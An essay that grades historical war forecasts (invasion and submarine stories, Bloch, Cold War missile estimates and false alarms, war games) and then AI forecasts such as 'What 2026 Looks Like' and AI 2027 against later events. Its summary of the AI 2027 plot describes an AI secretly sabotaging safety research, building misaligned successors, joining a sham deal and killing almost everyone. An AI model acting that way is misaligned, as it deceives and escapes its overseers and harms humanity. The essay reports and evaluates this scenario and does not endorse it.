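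By British figures, submarines sank 497,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping in February, 868,000 in April and 509,000 in August. The average from February to July was about 620,000 tons a month, which looks like success for the German plan, but many of these ships weren't British. Crawford, in *Sir Richard F. Crawford to President Woodrow Wilson*, put British losses from the beginning of February to 20 June at 1.8 million tons, or roughly 390,000 a month. Even so, enemy action sank 1,197 British merchant vessels in 1917, according to Hansard (1937).

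Price says that in April submarines were sinking one in four ships that entered the war zone, and that Britain had about six weeks' food left. Late that month the navy began grouping merchant ships into convoys protected by warships. A convoy was harder for a submarine to find than many separate ships, and far more dangerous to attack. Losses fell, and Britain didn't surrender.

The story was therefore badly wrong about scale. Sirius's own submarine sinks about 50,000 tons of shipping on its first day. In April 1917, the worst month of the war, the average for Germany's 105 submarines was about 8,000 tons each in the whole month. (Many of them were in port at any given time, so the boats at sea did better than that, but not remotely as well as Sirius.)

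Conan Doyle had already published a more accurate forecast. In an article of February 1913, quoted by Price, he wrote that he couldn't imagine submarines cutting off British supplies "even to a very large extent", though they would certainly raise prices and cause hardship. That describes what happened four years later fairly well. It would also have made a much less alarming story, since the country would have eaten less but got by.

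His judgement of the story changed too. In February 1915 he told the *Weekly Dispatch* that the German blockade was "murderous and unscrupulous but futile", and that the danger would have been real if the war had come five years later. By 1918 he claimed that events had fulfilled the prediction "even down to the smallest details", although he admitted that he hadn't foreseen how well the navy would respond.

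Conan Doyle had proposed more farming at home, tunnels under the Channel and cargo submarines. None of these defeated the German submarine campaign, and he conceded that the tunnels wouldn't have helped much with food in this war. A government that had fully believed "Danger!" would have understood the threat but might still have spent a fortune on the wrong remedy.

Some Germans claimed that Conan Doyle had given them the idea, which would make "Danger!" a self-fulfilling forecast. The claim reached the newspapers in February 1915, and The New York Times' *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids* (1915) reported his reply that he had written the story as a warning. His biographer Daniel Stashower, whom the BBC cites, thinks it unlikely that the story helped Germany and suspects the claim was propaganda. That seems right, because by then Germany had seen what its submarines could do to cruisers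 and was itself under a British blockade, so it hardly needed the story to get the idea.

### Bloch's argument from firepower

The best forecast of the land war came from a six-volume study of future war, not a story. Ivan Bloch, a banker and railway financier from Warsaw, published it in 1898 and started with weapons. With smokeless powder, a rifleman no longer gave away his position with every shot, and new rifles fired faster, further and on a flatter path, so attackers had to cross a much deeper zone of accurate fire. Bloch calculated that men in trenches would have a fourfold advantage over infantry advancing across open ground.

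He concluded from this that both sides would dig in, and told the journalist W. T. Stead in an interview that in the next war "the spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle". Neither army would be able to win a decisive victory. Governments would send millions of men to fight, the war would drag on, and the side whose economy and society held together longest would survive. He expected the war to end in famine and revolution.

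Much of this happened. By the end of 1914 a line of trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and hunger and revolution came to Russia in 1917 and to Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1918.

Bloch was wrong about how much modern states could endure. He expected their economies to fail quite soon, but governments borrowed, rationed food, moved women into factories and kept fighting for four years. He expected Russia to cope better than the industrial countries because it grew its own food, but Russia was the first great power to collapse. He also thought war between great powers had become impossible except as a form of suicide. He hoped rulers would recognize this and give up war, but they didn't, partly because their generals promised them a short one.

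He forecast what would happen if great powers fought each other with the weapons of 1898, so he didn't need to guess the enemy or the year. Readers could also judge each step separately, and those who doubted his economics could still accept his prediction of trench warfare. Le Queux's readers had to accept or reject the whole invasion. Wells chose essays over fiction for *Anticipations*, his 1901 series on the future, and explained in a note that fiction "permits of no open alternatives".

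Wells could easily have got the trenches in his story from Bloch's book, which appeared five years earlier, or from newspaper reports of the Boer War, so the story may not be an independent confirmation of Bloch. The machines were a more original idea, but Wells had them win in a day. The British first used tanks in September 1916, and it took two more years for them to help win the war.

### Could a reader in 1913 have picked the right story?

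With so many stories in print, some were bound to resemble the real war. The most striking coincidence is *The War of 189-* (1892), by Admiral Philip Colomb and several collaborators, which Linney describes. As in 1914, an assassination in the Balkans leads to a general European war, and Britain joins in when an invader violates Belgian neutrality, but the invader is France and Britain fights on Germany's side. Linney also lists an anonymous tale of 1889 in which the Russian fleet bombards Scarborough, which German warships shelled in December 1914.

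The anonymous author may have matched the war by chance. If each of 135 stories had an independent 2 percent chance of matching it in some startling way, the chance of at least one such match would be about 93 percent. Later readers forget the stories that didn't match, which makes the one they remember look like foresight.

Historians' samples can mislead as well. Linney notes that Cecil Eby's earlier count of 60 works found Russia as an enemy in only 8 (13 percent). Linney's longer list, which adds short stories, has Russia as an enemy in 27 percent. The stories about Russia had been forgotten, perhaps because the war they described never came. If people remember mainly the stories about Germany, the genre will look more accurate than it was.

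The fairer test is whether somebody could have recognised the good forecasts beforehand. The main idea of "Danger!" was available in 1913, though the story wasn't. Linney mentions *The Russia's Hope* (1888), in which Russian warships try to wipe out British trade, a prize-winning essay of 1898 on Britain's dependence on imported food, and *Starved into Surrender* (1904), about a naval blockade. Conan Doyle's article on submarines was in print by February 1913.

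A careful reader could have checked what each story assumed. Chesney's assumed that the Royal Navy was far away or sunk, and most other landing stories assumed something similar. The blockade story assumed only that Britain couldn't feed itself and that an enemy could sink merchant ships without first defeating the British fleet. Britain's dependence on imported food was a matter of public record, and Price puts the range of Germany's diesel submarines at about 3,000 miles. On this evidence, a reader in 1913 had good reason to worry more about blockade than about invasion, and to take trenches seriously as well.

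Such a reader couldn't have known how either would turn out. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, entrenched troops and machine guns killed attackers in huge numbers, as Bloch would have expected, but the attacking Japanese won. Many European officers decided that infantry with enough courage could still get through.

Asking naval experts would have helped even less. In June 1914 Admiral Sir Percy Scott argued that submarines had made battleships obsolete. Press' *Opinions of Experts* (1914) reported the reply of the naval writer Fred Jane, that submarines were too slow and sat too low in the water to see over the waves. On 15 August, five weeks before a submarine sank the three British cruisers, a contributor to The Spectator (1914) wrote that it was virtually impossible for a submarine to torpedo a warship whose crew had seen it, and believed that a very large majority of naval experts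 agreed.

Trusting the most gifted author wouldn't have worked either. Wells would have been a reasonable choice, since he got the trenches, the tanks and the bombing of cities at least roughly right. But in *Anticipations* he wrote that he couldn't imagine a submarine "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea".

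## Cold War scenarios and war games as forecasts

Critics can grade the invasion stories because Britain did eventually fight Germany. The stories about a third world war are harder to grade because NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought each other. Those stories may have been wrong about the danger, or they may have been right and the world was lucky. They may also have been self-defeating forecasts, because governments took the danger seriously and prevented a war.

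The 44 years without a nuclear war from 1946 to 1989 do little to settle this. If the chance of war had been 10 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one throughout the period would have been about 1 percent, so the annual risk was probably lower. But the chance of no war would have been 64 percent at an annual risk of 1 percent, and 96 percent at 0.1 percent. Peace was only one and a half times as likely at the lower of these two risks, so it is weak evidence for one over the other, even though they differ tenfold.

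Forecasts with a deadline are easier to grade. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience that if the arms race continued, some nuclear weapons would go off through accident, folly or madness within ten years at most. He called this a certainty. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons did crash in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium, but no accidental nuclear explosion occurred. Smaller claims that the scenarios relied on, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had, can also be checked.

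### Surprise attack and the missile gap

American planners worried most about a bolt from the blue, a surprise attack with no crisis beforehand. The attacker has to destroy nearly all of the victim's weapons at once, because the victim will hit back with any that survive. Around 1960 that seemed to require a large force of intercontinental missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun, and American analysts accepted this as fact. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of documents and essays published by the CIA, include a comparison of the agencies' estimates of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

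| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. By then the "missile gap" favoured the United States.

The analysts' main mistake was assuming that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of a missile they kept testing. The missile was so unwieldy that the Soviets built only four launchers for it and waited for a better model.

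Some of the evidence against a large force was available at the time. An expert panel had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 tests by mid-1959, but they did only 25. CIA analysts worked out that 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such a workforce. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites, and the only one it could confirm was the known test range. Believers in the gap could reply that American spy planes hadn't photographed most of the country.

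Self-interest may have affected the numbers too. In another estimate that year, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, predicted about 200 launchers for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50, which was still more than ten times the actual number.

Satellite photographs ended most of the argument in 1961, with help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. The September joint estimate, Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), puts the current force at 10 to 25 launchers and predicts 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The true figure, 91, fell inside that range. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. The other agencies had gone from a terrible forecast to a good one in under two years, mostly because they now had photographs.

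They had also been roughly right about Soviet medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most within range of NATO countries in Europe, so its missiles were a serious danger mainly to Europe. The few that could reach the United States threatened some of its cities but posed only a limited threat to its nuclear forces.

The fear of a disarming attack returned in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union really was building large numbers of missiles. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the intelligence, and its conclusions influenced official estimates of Soviet intentions. Team B's supporters argued that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. But *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that such an attack would have had a highly uncertain result, and that even a theoretical ability to carry it out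 probably wouldn't have helped the Soviets politically. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 study that found American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much Soviet leaders feared an American first strike.

### Accident stories and real false alarms

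In Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), a dying American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. He uses a plan meant for retaliation after an attack on Washington, and only he knows the code that will call the bombers back. His subordinates work out the code, but one damaged bomber flies on and fails to destroy its target. In *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, nobody wants a war. A faulty component transmits an order to attack Moscow to a group of bombers, and the crews follow their training and ignore attempts to recall them. When Moscow is destroyed, the American president has New York bombed to convince the Soviets that the attack on Moscow was an accident.

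No general is known to have ordered an unauthorized nuclear attack, as one does in *Red Alert*. *Fail-Safe* was closer to later events. The best-documented of these is the false alarm of 3 June 1980, which two American senators investigated and described step by step in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980).

At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles on their way from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, but NORAD had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so the bombers could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.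 Then the display showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and a little later a display at the Pentagon showed more from submarines.

The duty officers at four command posts conferred and soon agreed the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everybody knew there was no threat, which caused a flying command post in the Pacific to take off. The bomber crews then went back to their barracks. According to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the incident lasted about half an hour.

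NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see what they were sending.

| Stage | *Fail-Safe* | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the alert | An airliner off its course | False numbers in a message |
| Bombers' first response | Fly to waiting points | Start engines on the ground |
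| What the faulty part does | Sends an order to attack | Sends a warning of attack |
| Checking | Soviet jamming stops crews from checking the order | Officers compare the warning with satellites and radars |
| Result | Moscow and New York destroyed | Crews return to barracks |

Burdick and Wheeler were right that a cheap part could fail in a way its designers hadn't expected, and that bomber crews would react before anybody understood why. But in their story the fault produced an order that crews had to obey, while the real fault produced a warning that officers had time to doubt.

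The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because the displays showed a full-scale Soviet attack. A simulated attack meant for testing had somehow entered the live warning system. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, reported to President Carter that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and rejected the warning in less than six. Odom's White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwards the report. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but the president was not aboard.

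Later accounts are more alarming. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert that day, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown wrote within weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he had an obvious reason to reassure the president.

In a famous story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke at 3 a.m. to news of 2,200 missiles and came within a minute of calling the president. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely, since PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. The 2,200 figure would also fit a fault that turned zeros into twos. But the story comes from a colleague's memoir, so its details may be wrong whichever date is right.

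The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it had shot down a South Korean airliner. Its satellites appeared to detect five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false, partly because he didn't think the United States would start a war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

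#### How close were they?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Bomber crews had started their engines, but an attack would have required many more decisions by senior people. The senators also reported that from January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America and four of the more serious threat assessment conferences. Officers had never held a missile attack conference, the kind that includes the president.

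Those numbers are reassuring, but less than they look. Even if each threat assessment conference had a one-in-five chance of leading to a missile attack conference, there would be a 41 percent chance that none of the four did.

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials were too optimistic, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. He argues that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis might have led to something worse. Suppose a false alarm must get past four independent checks to start a war. If each check fails one time in a hundred, one alarm in 100 million gets through. If a crisis makes each check fail one time in five, one in 625 does. A system's good record in quiet years therefore doesn't show that it would be safe in a crisis, although Petrov's decision is some evidence that people can stay sceptical in a tense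 year.

Too much scepticism is also dangerous. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who dealt so well with false data would have recognised a real attack if stray data had preceded it.

### Hackett's war

In General Hackett's *The Third World War* (1978), war grows out of a crisis rather than an attack without warning or an accident. American and Soviet troops clash in Yugoslavia in 1985. Soviet leaders, fearing that their power is slipping away, attack NATO on 4 August with conventional and chemical weapons. NATO has had time to mobilise and barely holds. As their offensive fails, the Soviets destroy Birmingham with a single nuclear missile, and the British and Americans destroy Minsk in reply. A coup in Moscow ends the war on 22 August, and the Soviet empire falls apart.

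The balance of forces in Hackett's book is hard to treat as a forecast, because the assumptions behind it changed so much during drafting, as Michaels (2016) traces in *Revisiting General Sir John Hackett's The Third World War*. An early draft had the Warsaw Pact reaching the French border in as little as four days. The book's picture of the American army came largely from General William DePuy, who was helping to rebuild it after Vietnam. His claim, quoted in War Room, that by 1985 the army was "in better shape than anyone, especially the Soviets, realized" described what he hoped his reforms would achieve. The 1991 Gulf War gave the claim some support, since American forces easily defeated Iraqi units with Soviet tanks, but the Iraqi army was a poor substitute for the Soviet army in Germany.

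Hackett was more perceptive about how Soviet leaders saw their position. According to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, a later review for the American president found that Soviet leaders had believed the balance of power was turning against them, while Western analysts were still writing about Soviet superiority. Unlike the real leaders, those in Hackett's scenario respond to this fear by attacking.

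His treatment of escalation is less convincing. Defence-in-Depth says that he added the destruction of Birmingham more than halfway through the drafting, and that the details most likely came from a secret 1961 government study of what a one-megaton bomb would do to the city. Many critics found the single Soviet strike unrealistic. The historian Michael Howard noticed a bigger problem, that the book undermined its own argument for rearmament. The Soviets attack even after NATO has strengthened its defences to an impossible extent, and the extra weapons only delay nuclear war by a couple of weeks.

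Hackett's best prediction was the Soviet collapse, which appeared in every version of the story, including those with no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did break up in December 1991, four months after a failed coup, and Yugoslavia began to break up the same year. Hackett's committee was right that the Soviet Union was fragile, but it fell apart through economic decline, political reform and its republics' demands for independence, without the war against NATO that the committee had imagined.

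### War games

A novelist decides what every character does, but in a war game, people with different goals make some of those decisions. In the mid-1950s Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, two social scientists at RAND, developed a political game in which each team played a government. The teams wrote down their moves, and referees ruled out implausible ones, decided what happened next and added events that no government controlled, such as the death of a leader.

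The Pentagon ran similar games in the 1960s. Teams of officials and officers received a description of a crisis, argued about it and wrote their orders. A control team then moved the game forward in time and told them the consequences. Games like these can uncover possibilities that one writer would miss. The economist Thomas Schelling, who designed some of them, pointed out that nobody can draw up a list of things that would never occur to him.

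During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling ran games in which the players kept finding ways not to fight, even as the organisers added provocations. The players learned that it could be surprisingly hard to start a war. In Sigma II-64, a Pentagon game about Vietnam held in September 1964, the American team bombed North Vietnam, but the bombing didn't make the North give up, and the United States was drawn into a larger ground war. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, was one of the players. Within months he was recommending sustained bombing, and the real war went much as the game had.

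Sigma II-64 looks like a good forecast, but one successful game doesn't show that games are usually right. Games also can't establish the probability of a war. If three games out of ten end in nuclear war, it doesn't follow that three real crises out of ten would, because the organisers choose the crisis, the referees decide how well each move works, and the players know that nobody will die. A game can show that a sequence of decisions is possible and that reasonable people might make those decisions.

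Military exercises are even less useful for estimating probabilities, because their organisers often settle the main events in advance. In the scenario for Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, NATO couldn't stop a conventional attack by "Orange", the Soviet side. It used a limited number of nuclear weapons, and when that didn't stop the attack it used more, as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2013) describes. In Hackett's novel, by contrast, NATO's commanders refuse to use nuclear weapons first. The exercise didn't test Hackett's assumption, because its purpose was to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and the scenario therefore had to include their release. NATO's commander had also decided beforehand to reduce the amount of nuclear fighting in the exercise, according to a declassified report published by the National Security Archive.

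Exercises can still teach their participants something. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. Burr and Savranskaya cite a general who recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when he had to press a button, and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. Brezhnev may have come away with a better understanding of what a war would mean, though he learned nothing about how likely one was.

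### Surprise attack or accident?

Novelists wrote about both routes to nuclear war, and *Red Alert* and *Fail-Safe* made the accidental route famous. Planners put most of their effort into preparing for a surprise attack. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It also built radars and satellites to detect missiles, and kept bombers ready to take off within minutes. The National Security Archive judges that a surprise attack without a preceding crisis was always unlikely, because nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a confrontation such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but Washington planned for the worst case.

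No evidence has emerged that either superpower ever decided to launch a surprise attack. Accidents came closer to starting a war, since warning systems falsely indicated attacks and crews started their engines. The most dangerous moment was probably the Cuban missile crisis, which began as neither a surprise attack nor an accident, although there were false warnings during it too.

The planners' spending may still have been worthwhile. Their preparations may be why nobody tried a surprise attack. The warning systems also helped prevent accidents. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected alarms after checking the satellites and radars built to detect a surprise attack.

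But preparing for a surprise attack also made accidents more dangerous. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command systems, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles before enemy warheads had landed. Launching early keeps missiles from being destroyed in a surprise attack, but it leaves less time to find out whether a warning is false.

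During the Able Archer exercise, NATO rehearsed a slow escalation from conventional to nuclear war while some Soviet forces were preparing for a Western first strike. American crews sometimes mistakenly called their bombers' practice flights "strikes", which Soviet eavesdroppers could have misunderstood. A secret American review in 1990, released by the National Security Archive (2015), concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". If the review was right, the exercise could have helped to start a real war. The CIA had played down the danger in 1984, however, and historians still disagree about how serious it was.

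Governments did make some effort to prevent accidents. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a protocol on emergency messages about nuclear incidents that the superpowers signed in 1976. After the alarms of June 1980, NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like reports of an attack, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Carter's aides also discussed a White House study of accidental nuclear war. According to Odom's *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980), one of them thought it might help politically for the White House to appear in charge.

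Hart and Goldwater also criticised how the Air Force managed the warning system. Four commands shared responsibility for it, though the senators found no evidence that this had contributed to the alarms of June 1980. The military bought the system's computers under the same rules as its payroll computers, and the system that failed in 1979 and 1980 had taken 11 years to get from conception to use.

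## AI scenarios graded against events since 2021

AI scenarios are easier to grade than stories about a third world war, because their writers put dates on small events as well as on the catastrophe. The scenario tested over the longest period so far is "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote his best guess about AI in 2022, then what would follow from it in 2023, and so on through 2026. He later used much the same method for *AI 2027*.

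### The scenario of 2021

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions for the first three years and grades each one.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals don't add up to 35, so the last row here sums the years.)

The share of predictions that were fully correct fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, but even the lower figure is good for a story written before most people had used a chatbot. But the grader spent only about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was by then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some predictions, such as "The hype is building," were also very easy to satisfy.

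Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected companies to lose interest in just making models bigger and to let them work for longer before answering, which is roughly what happened. He had also expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026, but he wrongly thought companies would build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

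He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, and AI propaganda to help split the internet until American liberals and conservatives used separate technology. Neither happened. Some of his correct predictions had the wrong date. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as in the story.

The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo predicted technical details better than AI's effects on society. This matters for AI takeover scenarios because many of their later steps depend on what governments and companies choose to do.

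### The plot of *AI 2027*

In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviewed Lifland about the plot and how the team wrote it.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents that are impressive but unreliable |
| Late 2025 | The leading company, OpenBrain, builds huge data centres and trains an AI to help with AI research |
| Early 2026 | AI software improves 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone |
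| Mid-2026 | China's government brings its AI projects together and rushes to get more computing power |
| Early 2027 | AI does nearly all the coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model |
| Rest of 2027 | AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year |

In 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

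In the "race" ending, they carry on, and the AI designs successors that share its goals. In 2028 robots start building more robots. The United States and China then agree to run a jointly designed AI on new chips, but both countries' systems are misaligned and the deal is a sham. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which happens to work. The United States and China then make a similar deal, but this time the American AI has the goals its makers intended.

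The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They tried to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't come up with international politics that seemed realistic.

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues then wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, discarded that version and started again. The team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts directly in the plot. Its detailed forecasts of when AI would automate coding came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning rather than changing the plot, because moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team kept 2027, which Kokotajlo still considered the most likely year, even after his median forecast had moved to 2028.

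The team also avoided picking the most likely event at every step. If something very strange has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen. But the chance of at least one such event in three years is about 67 percent, so a story made only of best guesses would be too normal. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may still have been too normal.

### Grading the pace

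*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's first nine months with what happened. It gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress is on schedule and 0.5 if it is half as fast as predicted.

Company valuations allow a simple version of the calculation. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about two-sixths, or 0.33, of the scenario's pace.

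Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the story, the sudden acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027 and superintelligence to about mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and allowing for this moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

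Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the story, AI rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

#### Averages and a faulty graph

The 65 percent depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within categories such as computing power and revenue, then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

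Suppose, as an invented example, that those seven predictions were exactly on schedule and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at half speed. The average over predictions would be 73 percent, and the average over categories would be 60 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the average over categories, which gave their own scenario a lower score. They reasoned, sensibly, that computing power is a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

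Another result depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the team had published a graph with an incorrect curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of coding task they can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's 2025 forecasting model that matched the story's dates, so the intended forecast was almost exactly right. Compared with the curve on the published graph, the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the predicted pace, so a reader relying on that graph would conclude that AI was about a third behind schedule.

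#### The later grades

The team raised its estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Part of the rise since February may have come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly wrong one for SWE-bench.

The August review also found two clear failures. The Chinese government had apparently not brought its AI projects together, although Chinese models were about as far behind American ones as the story predicted. The public also cared less about AI than the authors had predicted, at least according to the survey they had chosen, and they called this their biggest error. The race between American companies was also closer than in the story, which had a gap of three to nine months, while in February Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real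 lead at no more than two months.

An independent online tracker follows 53 predictions from the story. In 2026 it listed 27 of them, or 51 percent, as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Another 22 were untestable so far or only "emerging", and excluding them raises the share to 27 out of 31, or 87 percent. Both figures are fair, so a headline about how many predictions "came true" is hard to interpret without the categories.

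Sarma and colleagues recommend that people who don't work for the forecasters or the AI companies test influential AI forecasts, as already happens with climate models. Most of the detailed grading of *AI 2027* still comes from the people who wrote it. They have published their spreadsheet and admitted embarrassing errors, but they also chose which predictions to count.

### The curve behind the date

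The most detailed criticism of the timelines model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The physicist examined the code and found problems throughout, most of which remained after Lifland updated the model that June. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic response, much of the critique concerns a growth curve for time horizons that the team never justified.

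In ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, but in the team's "superexponential" version each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in five years, almost regardless of where it starts. If each doubling takes only 1 percent less time, this takes 50 years. A few years of noisy data can't reliably distinguish the two rates, so the forecast depends heavily on a guess at the percentage.

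Lifland told Filan that the method's two biggest limitations are that the shape of this curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about how long a time horizon AI needs before it can replace programmers. He still thinks growth must eventually be superexponential, because an AI better than humans at every task would succeed at tasks of any length. This is a decent argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but not that it does so before 2028. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45 percent weight in the original model and now gives it 90 percent, though with a wide range of possible curves.

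Titotal criticizes the model, and the story could still turn out roughly right even if every objection is correct. But the objections do mean that the model gave readers less reason to believe the 2027 date than its graphs and simulations suggested.

### The authors' changing dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' past median forecasts of when AI will match or surpass top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

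| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

After the team released a new timelines model at the end of December 2025, newspapers reported that it had moved its dates later. Several exaggerated the change by comparing 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with the new model's output. Still, Kokotajlo's median had moved more than two years later in nine months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

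Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but when a median moves this much in a few months, plans should not depend on a particular year being right.

Other forecasts have moved a lot too. Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before. Prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly give dates in the 2030s. The wording of the question matters even more than the method. The surveyed researchers' median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

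### Forecasts without a story

A scenario's accurate predictions don't show that writing a story helped, because people who just answered a list of questions may have predicted equally well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
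| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
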